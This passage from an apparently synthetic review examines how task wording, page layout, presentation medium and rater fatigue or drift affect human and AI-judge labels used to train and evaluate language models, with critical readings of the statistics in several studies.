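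The direction of these effects is hard to predict. Kern and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), in which raters labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions were on one page. When the questions were on separate pages, raters labelled 35.4% or 33.8% offensive, depending on the order. Splitting the questions made the offensive label less common in the earlier experiment but more common in the later one.

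The tweets have no gold labels, so it isn't known which of the five versions is the most accurate. If each tweet has one correct label, some versions must produce more errors than others. If offensiveness is partly a matter of opinion, the versions may instead lead people to use different thresholds for what counts as offensive. Kern and colleagues report that survey researchers have found opinion questions to be more sensitive to wording than factual ones. For example, people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television.

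### How the differences carried over to trained models

Kern and colleagues used the labels from each version to train a separate set of models based on BERT, an early language model from Google. They compared the models' predictions for 750 new tweets. The table shows how closely those predictions agreed, next to the agreement between the raters' majority labels. Both columns use alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

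| Versions compared | Raters' majority labels | Models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language: one page against the other versions | 0.63 to 0.66 | 0.68 to 0.75 |
| Offensive language: the other versions with each other | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Hate speech: all versions with each other | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.75 to 0.84 |

Some of the disagreement between raters would have occurred even if the task had stayed the same. Only three people labelled each tweet in each version, and the researchers did not run the same version twice with different people. Random errors partly average out when a model trains on thousands of labels, which may be why the models agreed with each other more than the raters did. For offensive language, however, models trained on the one-page labels still differed from the others. This suggests the page changed what raters counted as offensive, not just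 how often they made random mistakes.

The one-page models were also the worst at predicting offensive-language labels pooled from all five versions. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for offensive and inoffensive tweets, was 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. Four-fifths of the test labels came from other versions of the task, which may have disadvantaged the one-page models. But models did not generally do better on labels from their own version, so this can't be the whole explanation. The figures measure agreement with raters, so a model could also score lower because it had learned a different standard.

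The BERT models in this experiment are much smaller than current language models, and they classified single tweets instead of learning from comparisons. The experiment still shows that changing the page design can affect a model trained on the labels, even when the tweets and definitions stay the same.

### AI judges on the same tweets

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), Reiter, Kern and colleagues gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4. They used 12 versions of the task and ran each one three times. Depending on the version, the models answered two questions about each tweet separately or together, and the order varied when the questions were together. The models judged either one tweet or six at a time. In some versions, they also reported how confident they were.

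The models were consistent when the researchers repeated the same version, with a median kappa of 0.91, but the median fell to 0.76 when the version changed. Agreement with the majority of Kern and colleagues' raters was lower still, at 0.54. A team that tested a model by repeating one prompt could conclude that its labels were stable, even though rearranging the same questions would change many of them.

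The task design affected the models more than it affected people. Reiter and colleagues calculated how much the share of tweets given each label varied between versions of the task, excluding versions that asked for confidence. The standard deviation for offensive language was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 3.3 for people, and for hate speech it was 5.1 for the models and 2.7 for people. The comparison is approximate because the models and people were not given identical sets of versions.

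The same change could have opposite effects on people and models, or on different models. Putting the questions together reduced people's offensive-language labels by about six percentage points. It increased the models' offensive-language labels by 1.1 points when the hate speech question came first, which was the order people saw, and by 2.7 points when the offensive-language question came first. Judging six tweets at once made hate speech labels more common in three models and less common in four. Project teams therefore can't rely on AI judges as a cheap way to predict how human raters will respond to their instructions.

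### Features, rules and personal views

The experiments on tweets changed how the questions were arranged. Wording can also change what raters have to decide, for example from whether a text has a certain feature to whether it breaks a rule. Kern and colleagues' instructions include a tweet that calls for a boycott of a sports team whose name is a slur. A rater asked whether the tweet contains a hateful term should answer yes, but the instructions say the tweet isn't hate speech, because the writer is objecting to racism.

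Labels can therefore be accurate for the question raters saw but wrong for the project's purpose. Suppose a company has a rule against dangerous medical advice but asks raters only whether an answer names a dose of medicine. Out of 100 answers, 40 do. If raters who knew the rule would object to only 25 of these, treating every "yes" as a violation would mislabel 15 acceptable answers. A model trained on these labels might learn to avoid naming doses even when they are correct and useful.

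Researchers can often check the labels from feature questions. Deciding whether an answer breaks a rule may require judgment about context, exceptions and how serious the problem is. Projects can ask both questions, but the response to one may not settle the other. In Huynh and colleagues' data, even experts who judged the same answers both overall and requirement by requirement gave overall scores that did not simply follow the number of requirements met.

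Instructions also differ in whose standard raters should use. Under descriptive instructions, such as "How much do you like this answer?", raters give their own views. Under prescriptive instructions, raters must apply a given standard even if they disagree with it. The instruction to ignore writing conventions is prescriptive, because a rater who hates spelling mistakes still has to overlook them.

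This difference determines what accuracy means. With prescriptive instructions, researchers can check a label against the standard, so a disagreement points to a mistake or an unclear standard. With descriptive instructions, the item is a matter of taste, so pushing raters to agree would remove information about how people's views vary.

Many instructions don't make clear which of these is intended. Kern and colleagues gave raters definitions, but defined offensive language partly by whether it is "highly offensive to certain individuals or groups". Raters still had to decide which people to consider and how offended those people would be. If two raters disagree about a tweet, it is hard to tell whether one has misapplied the definition or they have different views.

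The word "helpful" causes similar problems when people rate AI answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF often fails to capture genuine preferences. They point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could apply their own meaning consistently, so testing whether raters repeat their own judgments would not reveal the confusion. Researchers who want a particular meaning have to state it. Those who want to know what different people find helpful should keep the raters' labels separate instead of treating the minority view as an error.

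### Rewording the item

Raters may also react to the wording of the text they judge. Ghafouri and colleagues asked 15 people to rate, from 1 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various requests. Two pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. The mean ratings within each pair differed by 17.7 points on average, but the difference was statistically significant for only one pair (p = 0.025).

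This is weak evidence because it comes from only 15 people and two pairs. The researchers also report that about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with the averages. If the reported standard deviation of 11.5 describes the two pairs, their average shifts were about 26 and 10 points. But if only two people moved by 15 points or more, the largest possible average shift for a pair is about 25 points, and that would require both of them to move across the whole scale and everyone else to move 14 points in the same direction.

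The survey also doesn't clearly test how to word instructions, because these pairs reworded the request being judged, not the question put to raters. Ghafouri and colleagues give one example that changes the question, from how much people "like" an answer to how much they "prefer" it, but they report no separate result for it.

They also analysed PluriHarms, an existing dataset of harm ratings from 100 people, and found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 281 cases, one person had rated both requests in a pair. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate the controls while suppressing automatic shutdown.

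Average scores help to separate the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency. The two reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so people tended to rate one wording as more harmful. For a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because many people moved in each direction and their changes nearly cancelled out. That could happen if people had trouble repeating their own ratings, and these data don't show how much scores would have changed if people had rated the same wording twice.

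Whether two requests are equivalent is also a matter of judgment. Someone could argue that suppressing an automatic shutdown is worse than ignoring an alarm, although raters on average considered the request that mentioned the shutdown less harmful. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that an independent check would strengthen their findings.

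### Testing a rubric before using it

For items with checkable answers, a team can test whether a rubric improves accuracy by randomly assigning raters to work with or without it. If experts provide the gold labels, they should do so without the rubric, or the labels may repeat its mistakes.

A small trial of a rubric can easily miss a useful improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% at the 5% significance level, a project needs about 1,250 labels with the rubric and 1,250 without it. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% takes about 290 of each. These figures hold only if the labels are independent, so a trial in which each rater judges many items will usually need more.

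On matters of taste, the project can instead test which version of the instructions produces labels that better predict its intended users' choices. If the instructions are meant to invite a range of views, the project should also check that they don't just make raters' answers more alike.

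## How does the layout of the page change what raters notice?

Raters can apply a rubric only to what they notice in an answer. Most feedback pages show two blocks of text and leave raters to find the differences. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that researchers often treat the page as an implementation detail, although it affects the quality of the feedback they collect. A few experiments have recorded what raters look at or tested whether changing the page changes their judgments.

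### What raters read and what they skip

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how people read before they choose between two answers. The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific to judge 1,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, with three people per pair. The page blurred all the text except a small area around the mouse pointer, so raters had to move the pointer along the lines to read them. A prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words, and the researchers left out the longest tenth of the items.

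Raters often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped few words at the start of an answer and more towards the end. On average, they skipped 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. The researchers suggest that people recognise the weaker answer early and stop reading it. But a rater who stops early may also reject an answer because they missed its most useful part at the end, and can easily miss a mistake in the last few lines.

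Raters also reread often, returning to the prompt or an answer in 54% of trials. They went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the rejected answer in 25.4%. Of the raters who reread anything, 74% looked at their eventual choice last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check, but some raters may have favoured whatever they had just read.

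The researchers then compared pairs of raters who gave an item the same label with pairs who did not.

| Average for each rater | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Moves between the prompt and the answers | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Reading time per word of the answers | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |

The share of words read looks low partly because the pointer passes quickly over words like "a" and "the". Raters who agreed reread more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth more between the two answers. The differences are small. An extra 23 milliseconds per word adds about six seconds to the time spent reading two average answers. The differences also don't show that reading faster would improve the labels, since difficult pairs probably cause both slow reading and disagreement.

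De Langis and colleagues infer from the last row that skimming doesn't necessarily make labels worse. But two raters who both skip the paragraph with an error may well give the same label. Agreement was also modest, with an alpha of 0.25, and the new labels matched the dataset's original ones 59% of the time.

The blurred page may have changed how people read. Raters spent 315 milliseconds per word, or about 190 words a minute, and some pilot participants complained that the mouse slowed them down. On an ordinary page, raters can glance ahead to the end of an answer, so they may skip different parts than they would on a blurred one.

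### Splitting answers into claims

Shi was also the lead author of *DxHF*, which tests a page designed to make differences between answers easier to find. When a rater clicks a "decompose" button, a list of short claims appears beside each answer. GPT-4 writes the claims, keeping the answer's wording where possible. For example, it produces four claims, one for each fact, from a sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films and is developing a feature.

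Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation, and the page prints less relevant claims in lighter grey. The software also draws a line, labelled with a keyword, between claims in the two answers that have similar meanings. Pointing at a claim highlights the passage it came from and its counterpart in the other answer. Raters can sort the claims by relevance and can still read the full answers. Unlike an AI fact-checker, the page doesn't tell raters whether a claim is true.

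In the main experiment, 160 people from Prolific each judged five comparisons with DxHF and five on a plain side-by-side page, and the researchers balanced which page came first. Participants matched the HH-RLHF label 61.6% of the time on the plain page and 66.3% with DxHF, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). They also took an average of 18 seconds longer per comparison with DxHF. At these rates, DxHF yields one more matching label for every 21 comparisons, and those 21 comparisons take a little over six minutes longer.

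Some of the gain may have come from the extra 18 seconds rather than the layout, because no group spent that extra time on the plain page. A test that held time constant would separate the two effects.

The gain was larger, at 6.4 percentage points, among participants who were less certain of their choices. This group included 138 of the 160 participants, because the researchers excluded only those who gave the highest confidence rating. If both figures are simple averages over participants, the other 22 were about six points less accurate with DxHF. That difference could easily be chance in such a small group, but it gives no reason to expect DxHF to help confident raters.

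### How far the DxHF result reaches

The experiment used only ten comparisons, so a 47-point rise in accuracy on one of them, with no change on the other nine, would have been enough to produce the average gain of 4.7 points. The significance test allows for differences between participants, but it doesn't show that the result would hold for new items. HH-RLHF, the source of the gold labels, is also a weak reference. If the label on the item with the largest gain were wrong, DxHF would have led people towards the worse answer on that item.

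To make a fair test of reading, the researchers chose pairs of answers that took no specialist knowledge to judge. Each answer had at least five sentences, and the two differed by no more than 30 words. The similar lengths prevented raters from simply picking the longer answer, but the lack of specialist material means the result provides little evidence about how people rate advanced code or medical advice. The researchers also excluded people who spent less than ten seconds per response. This removed the most hurried raters, although they had hoped to help careless raters as well as careful ones.

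Another 36 people used three versions of DxHF (the full one, one without the links and one without the fading) and judged three comparisons with each, which gave 108 labels per version.

| Version | Accuracy | Labels matching HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 66.7% | 72 |
| No links | 65.7% | 71 |
| No fading | 63.0% | 68 |

The full version beat the other two by one label and four labels, far too few to show that either feature improves accuracy. Participants' ratings of usefulness did differ significantly between the versions, with the full version rated highest. The test did not include a plain page.

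A simulation in the same paper supports splitting answers into claims, but the simulation's design may explain the result. The researchers had a language model score the helpfulness of whole answers, or of separate claims, from 0 to 1. A simulated rater then chose between the answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, with each score multiplied by β, which sets how reliably the rater follows the scores. When β is 0 the rater guesses, and when it is 10 they nearly always pick the higher score. Judging claims was more accurate than judging whole answers when β was below 2, which the researchers take to mean that splitting answers helps unreliable raters.

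However, the paper describes an answer's score as the average of its claims' scores, while its formulas add them up. Suppose two answers with ten claims each deserve scores of 0.7 and 0.6. With β at 1, a rater who compares these whole-answer scores picks the better answer 52% of the time, while one who compares totals of 7 and 6 picks it 73% of the time without having noticed anything more. If the simulation used totals, the larger numbers alone could have produced much of the advantage.

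### When software chooses what to emphasise

Fading some claims also gives a model influence over the label. In the election example, a relevance model might give a low score to the honest answer's admission of ignorance, because it isn't about elections, and a high score to the misleading explanation. The page would then fade the admission, which is what makes the honest answer better. Every rater would see the same emphasis, so a majority vote wouldn't correct the mistake.

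*DxHF* acknowledges that its interface may itself bias raters. Participants' choices varied less with DxHF and were closer to the consensus, which could mean that they noticed more of what mattered or that they all followed the same cues. The designers tried to limit this risk by keeping the claims in their original order unless a rater sorts them, and by leaving the full text on the screen.

The researchers also say DxHF doesn't suit judgments of tone, style or overall coherence. An apology can contain all the right statements and still sound cold, and a list of claims would hide that. One participant warned that raters might analyse the claims without reading the text as a whole. Others preferred the plain page for simple questions and DxHF for complicated ones, so making the claims optional is sensible.

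### A highlighting tool that raters praised

A simpler aid lets raters do the highlighting themselves. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) tested one with six trained raters at Google who had used the old page for at least six months. On the new page, a rater could click a word to highlight it everywhere it appeared in an article and its summaries. This makes it quicker to check details such as whether a summary mentions a particular person.

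Agreement fell from an average kappa of 0.59 on the old page to 0.46 on the new one. It rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items, perhaps because the raters were getting used to the tool. But the task had also changed from picking the best of five summaries to picking and ranking as many as they liked, and the raters judged a different batch of 500 articles. The pilot therefore can't show whether the highlighting, the harder task or the new articles lowered agreement.

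The raters' individual results don't clearly link the fall in agreement to the highlighting tool either. One rater never highlighted a word and was the only one whose average agreement with the others didn't fall (0.44 on the old page and 0.46 on the new). But the rater who highlighted the most words, 509, had the highest average agreement on the new page, at 0.48.

All six raters said the highlighting was useful, including one who never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people may praise a new tool because they want to keep their jobs. Click records are a better guide to whether raters use a feature, although they don't show whether it helps.

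### Pointing out details in robot videos

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) went further and gave raters information that they would have found hard or impossible to see for themselves. Raters watched pairs of short videos of a robot arm moving a can from one table to another, and chose the video they preferred in each pair. Developers can use such choices to train robots.

The FARPLS page has buttons that replay important moments, such as a collision or the point where the robot lets go. It also shows a chart of the most unusual feature of each video, such as its speed or the force of contact. The software groups similar videos and begins with pairs from different groups, so raters see a wide range of behaviour before they settle on their criteria. After every ten or so new pairs, it repeats an earlier one. It encourages raters who make the same choice and suggests a break to those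 who change their minds.

In a randomized study, 42 people used either FARPLS or a plain page with two videos and a progress bar. Each person judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. On the repeats, people made the same choice as before 79% of the time with the plain page and 89% with FARPLS, a difference of about one repeat per person. The average total time was 22.5 minutes with the plain page and 31.3 minutes with FARPLS.

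This gain is hard to interpret. Only the FARPLS group received messages about their consistency, which may have encouraged them to remember and repeat earlier choices. The software also arranged the order of the pairs, so the repeated ones may have been easier. The researchers did not test the replay buttons, charts, ordering and messages separately. They also had no gold labels to show whether the more consistent choices were better.

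The interviews give better evidence that the page changed what people noticed. Of the 21 people who used the plain page, 18 said they had neglected power use and 14 said they had neglected contact force, neither of which was visible in the videos. Eight had neglected the angle at which the robot held the can, which was visible. People in the FARPLS group reported noticing all these features. They could still decide that a feature didn't matter, and some considered power use only when videos were otherwise similar.

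Raters were poor judges of what they had missed. The two groups averaged 4.0 and 3.9 on a seven-point scale asking whether they might have overlooked important details, and their confidence in their labels did not differ significantly. The FARPLS group found the work less boring and more rewarding, which may help a project keep its raters. But the similar confidence ratings suggest that surveying raters wouldn't reveal what a page causes them to miss.

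### Which answer comes first

The position of an answer can also affect a rater's choice, but De Langis and colleagues randomly placed each answer on the left or the right and found no significant preference for either side. Their raters could move freely between the two answers, so position didn't determine which one they read last.

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) presented answers one after the other, as text or speech. Participants scored each answer on a slider from 1 to 100 with hidden numbers. They tended to score the second answer higher. This advantage was an estimated 2.6 points for speech and did not differ significantly for text, so the order of presentation is a more likely cause than the medium.

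An advantage of this size mainly affects close decisions. When participants picked a winner, their scores for the two answers differed by an average of 28 points for speech and 42 for text. Randomising the order stops one model from benefiting more than another, but it doesn't correct the individual labels that the order has changed. Broukhim and colleagues recommend collecting scores as well as varying the order, because researchers can later adjust a score for its position, but not a single either-or choice.

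### Reading an answer and hearing it

The same experiment compared judgments of identical answers presented as text and as audio. The researchers took 100 conversations from PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of AI answers, and used speech software to record two answers for each. After exclusions, 94 people remained, and each judged up to 20 pairs, either all as text or all as audio. Listeners had to play each recording in full before they could move on, while readers could skim.

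| Measure | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one person's score | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Reliability of the average of about nine people | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Average time per pair | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |

Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves instead of from differences between raters and random noise. If one person's score has a reliability of R, the average of k people has a reliability of:

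kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

When one rater's reliability (R) is 0.24, the average rating from three people has a reliability of 0.49, and the average from nine has a reliability of 0.74. Listeners were about as reliable as readers, with no statistically significant differences between them, but they took much longer.

Longer answers received higher scores in both text and audio, but the effect of length was about 40% larger for text. Listeners can't see how long an answer is or skim it, which may explain the difference. The evidence is borderline (p = 0.045), and it doesn't show that listeners were more accurate.

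When the researchers averaged the scores for each answer, readers and listeners preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, compared with 50 expected by chance. The differences can't all be attributed to the medium, because many pairs were close and two separate panels of readers would also have disagreed on some of them. The high reliability figures don't rule this out, because they describe scores for all 200 answers. People can agree that the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another while disagreeing about which of two similar answers to the same prompt is better.

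The medium seemed to matter for some prompts. A statistical model that let the medium's effect vary by prompt fitted the scores significantly better than one that didn't. The winner changed with the medium for 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation, compared with 35% of the others. Both groups read the earlier conversation as text, so listeners had to connect what they heard with what they had read.

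The voice may also have affected the scores, since a more expressive one brought the gap between listeners' scores closer to the gap between readers' scores in follow-up tests. All the answers were model outputs written to be read, so the results apply to the common shortcut of turning text into speech and assuming that the old labels still hold. Broukhim and colleagues argue against that assumption, and the weak agreement supports them. Collecting new labels from listeners is safer for a voice assistant.

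### Which layouts have improved accuracy?

Researchers have measured the effect on label accuracy for only one of these designs, DxHF, and its gain of 4.7 points depends on ten items with doubtful gold labels. The FARPLS experiment measured consistency and satisfaction, while the highlighting pilot measured agreement. Choices between many of the robot videos and conversations were partly a matter of taste, so there may be no gold label for them. But a collision or a wrong date is checkable, and a better page should help raters find it.

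A project could test this by randomly assigning raters to different page layouts and putting a known error near the start of an answer for some raters and near the end for others. If raters miss the late errors more often, the traces from de Langis and colleagues suggest they may be stopping before the end. These researchers propose asking a comprehension question about the end of each answer so that people finish reading it. They haven't tested the idea, but it would be much simpler to add than a new interface, and it wouldn't require a model to decide which parts of an answer matter.

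## How does fatigue change labels over a session or a project?

A rater may judge the last comparison of the day differently from the first, most obviously because of fatigue. Raters also improve with practice, lose interest over weeks, and gradually change what they count as a good answer. The people running a project need to know which of these is happening, because rest helps with only some of them.

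### Four kinds of change

Tiredness builds up within a session and eases after a break. Boredom grows over days or weeks and doesn't go away after a night's sleep. Learning makes raters faster and often more accurate. The judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiment, for example, improved with practice. Drift is a change in the rater's standard. A rater who flagged every doubtful claim at first may flag only the glaring ones after hundreds of answers.

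Project teams can look for these changes by mixing in test items, which have gold labels, and repeated items, which the rater has already judged. The table shows the signs to expect.

| Change | Test items | Repeats | Response time | Runs of identical labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Accuracy falls, then recovers after a break | More reversals, in both directions | Longer, unless the rater starts rushing | May lengthen late in a session |
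| Boredom | Accuracy falls over weeks | More reversals, in both directions | Shorter | Longer |
| Learning | Accuracy rises | Fewer reversals as practice builds up | Shorter, then level | Little change |
| Drift | Errors shift towards one label | Reversals mostly in one direction | No fixed pattern | Longer if one label becomes more common |

Response time alone can't show whether a rater has sped up from practice or from boredom. In the drift-diffusion model, a rater with a drift rate of 0.5 and a threshold of 2 is right 88% of the time and takes 3.05 time units. If practice doubles the drift rate, the time falls to 1.9 units and accuracy rises to 98%. If boredom lowers the threshold to 1.5 instead, the time also falls to 1.9 units, but accuracy drops to 82%.

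Overall accuracy can hide a drifting standard. Researchers separate a person's ability from their standard with two measures:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the person distinguishes the two kinds of item better, and a higher c means they are more reluctant to flag an item. Suppose a rater checks answers for factual errors, and half the answers contain one.

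| Rater | Faulty answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Tired | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| More reluctant to flag | 70% | 12% | 79% | 1.70 | 0.33 |

A tired rater and a reluctant rater miss the same number of errors. A break may help the tired rater, but the reluctant one needs a reminder of the standard.

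### Speeding up early in a session

Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, analysed labels that 44 students in Germany and Turkey gave to tweets about a US presidential debate. They note that the time per tweet drops rapidly early in a session and then levels off, and cite earlier work in which labels became more reliable towards the end. This looks like learning, so a project that treated faster labelling as carelessness might discard its better labels.

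The experiment doesn't show what happens when students tire. The researchers compared each student's first 25 tweets with the next 25 and left out any later ones to avoid the effects of fatigue.

### Long sessions with mammograms

The best evidence on long sessions comes from breast cancer screening, where specialists judge one set of X-ray images after another and later tests supply gold labels. Psychologists have expected detection to fall during such work since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes.

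In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, randomised 37,724 batches, covering about 1.2 million women, to have the second reader go through them in either the same order as the first or the opposite order. If readers miss more cancers late in a batch, opposite orders should help the two readers find more between them, because the other reader sees those images early.

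Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they read the cases in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they read them in the same order. They recalled 4.14% and 4.17% of women, respectively, for further tests. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the median batch had 35 cases, and 40 cases take 20 to 30 minutes to read, so the batches may have been too short for tiredness to affect the results.

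*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's records to study longer stretches of up to 200 cases without a 20-minute break. The share of women a reader recalled fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, and the average time per case fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. The fall in recalls came mainly from fewer false alarms. The researchers think that readers' standard drifted, making them more reluctant to recall women, and that breaks partly reset it. Differences between the women don't explain the pattern, because it also appeared when readers went through batches in reverse.

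The researchers found no significant fall in cancer detection, but their estimate is consistent with a small one. Every five further cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by an estimated 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 cases, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 4%, with an interval from a fall of 11% to a rise of 2%. This is close to the result of a Norwegian study in which detection fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, although the researchers contrast the two findings.

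Raters of AI answers also set their own pace, and the text stays on the screen, unlike a signal on a radar display. However, they are rarely specialists, and they may care less about a poor answer than a radiologist does about a missed cancer. This drift matters most for labels with a threshold, such as ratings, ties and flags for harmful content. If raters judged one model's answers before another's and flagged harmful answers 30% less often by the end of the session, as readers did with recalls, a developer could mistake the drift for an improvement in safety.

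### Months of the same work

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) followed Mechanical Turk workers through three tasks that ran for three to nine months. Average accuracy, judged by other workers' majority votes, hardly changed, going from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing parts of images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about images, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other people's answers. Workers got faster, and their image descriptions became slightly more repetitive, which may be a sign of boredom that the accuracy figures don't reflect.

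These averages cover only people who completed at least 100 tasks. Just 128 of the 2,179 people who wrote questions did so, and the averages exclude anyone who got bored and left early. The researchers also measured time as a percentage of each person's whole period on the task, so a dip at the end of every session would not show up in the averages.

In a further experiment with 1,134 workers, the researchers randomly varied the accuracy required for work to be accepted. Workers kept to their usual quality whatever the requirement, and many who fell short of a high requirement stopped working on the tasks. A worker's first five tasks predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4%. For simple tasks, choosing raters carefully at the start may therefore matter more than watching for a decline in quality.

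### Three raters and seven batches

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger change. Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, in a training round and seven batches. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five possible labels and the paper's version of kappa, these values correspond to raw agreement of about 94% and 68%.

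The students worked separately, and agreement was highest on tweets that all three labelled at nearly the same time.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet around the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases in the same way. But the average gap between labels of the same tweet also grew during the project, from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last. Tweets with short gaps probably came mostly from early batches, which the students labeled soon after discussing their training examples. Some later batches also coincided with tests and the end of term. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would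 help separate these explanations.

A gradual change in standards doesn't explain the table very well either. Agreement drops sharply once the gap between labels passes a minute, then stays level for gaps of up to a day. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but students who labeled the same tweet within a minute of each other may have been sitting together, and the logs don't record whether they talked.

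The average length of a run of identical labels rose from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the students. The researchers interpret this as a sign of labelling automatically, but the mix of tweets also affects run length. If tweets come in random order, the expected average is 1 divided by (1 − the sum of the squared label shares). The final dataset was about 42% neutral, 41% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.6. A batch with 55% negative, 35% neutral and 10% positive tweets would give 1.8, even if the rater were fully attentive.

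The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9. The biggest speedup came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, so at least part of it was probably due to learning.

Three raters are too few to show how raters in general behave. One person could have caused the whole decline. If two students had kept a kappa of 0.92 with each other while the third's agreement with both fell to 0.44, the average would still be 0.60. The study had no gold labels, so the results don't show whether accuracy fell. Most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", and some of those tweets may not have a single right label.

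### Do strained raters prefer a different tone?

Working conditions might also change which answers raters prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained psychological strain may come to favor answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate the user unconditionally and put off practical advice. The strain could come from reading about violence or self-harm, in the comparisons or in other work such as content moderation.

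If a share f of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises their probability of choosing the validating answer by δ, the overall preference for that answer rises by f × δ. If a fifth of labels are affected and the shift is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which is a score gap of 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Adding raters who work under the same conditions wouldn't remove the gap.

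These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that little is known about strain in people who compare answers.

They propose auditing models' answers to 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral information and ambiguous safety cases. Software would measure features such as how many validating phrases an answer contains and how soon they appear. If the hypothesis is right, these features will be concentrated in answers to distressed users, whereas general training towards warmth would raise them everywhere. This is a weak test, since a well-rested rater would probably also want more warmth in an answer about grief than in one about train times.

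The planned pilot compares three stages of Tulu 3, an open model whose preference ratings came from GPT-4o. It could show whether the measurements are reliable, but not whether strained people caused the tone. Testing that directly would require companies' private records of what each rater had read and chosen. A shift in tone choices would mean that labels depended partly on what raters had been reading that day, but the labels wouldn't necessarily be wrong, because such choices are largely a matter of taste.

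### Caps, breaks, random order and repeats

There is little direct evidence for any particular session length. In the laboratory study *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), people began to show signs of fatigue after an hour of labelling. The 2024 mammogram paper describes an experiment with 22 airport baggage screeners, some of whom worked for 20 minutes and others for up to 60, with breaks when they chose. The two groups detected simulated threats equally well, but an experiment this small could easily miss a real difference. Performance did decline over time when bags arrived quickly.

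The 2024 paper recommends letting mammogram readers choose their own session length, up to 200 cases. CLAHRC WM, an English health research partnership, suggests batches of up to 60, based on the earlier trial. For people rating AI outputs, sessions of about an hour, with the freedom to stop earlier, seem a reasonable starting point, which a project can adjust using its own test items.

Breaks seem to help keep people working. *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* found that short breaks made Mechanical Turk workers more likely to continue when batches lasted for hours. On a quick image task, however, a break with a game made people quit, and the slight gains in accuracy weren't significant. In a randomised experiment with 680 participants, de Groot and Gadiraju (2024) kept people working on monotonous tasks for longer by giving them customisable avatars. Retention isn't always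 good for labels, though. In Hata and colleagues' experiment, the people who left when the requirement was high were often the less accurate workers.

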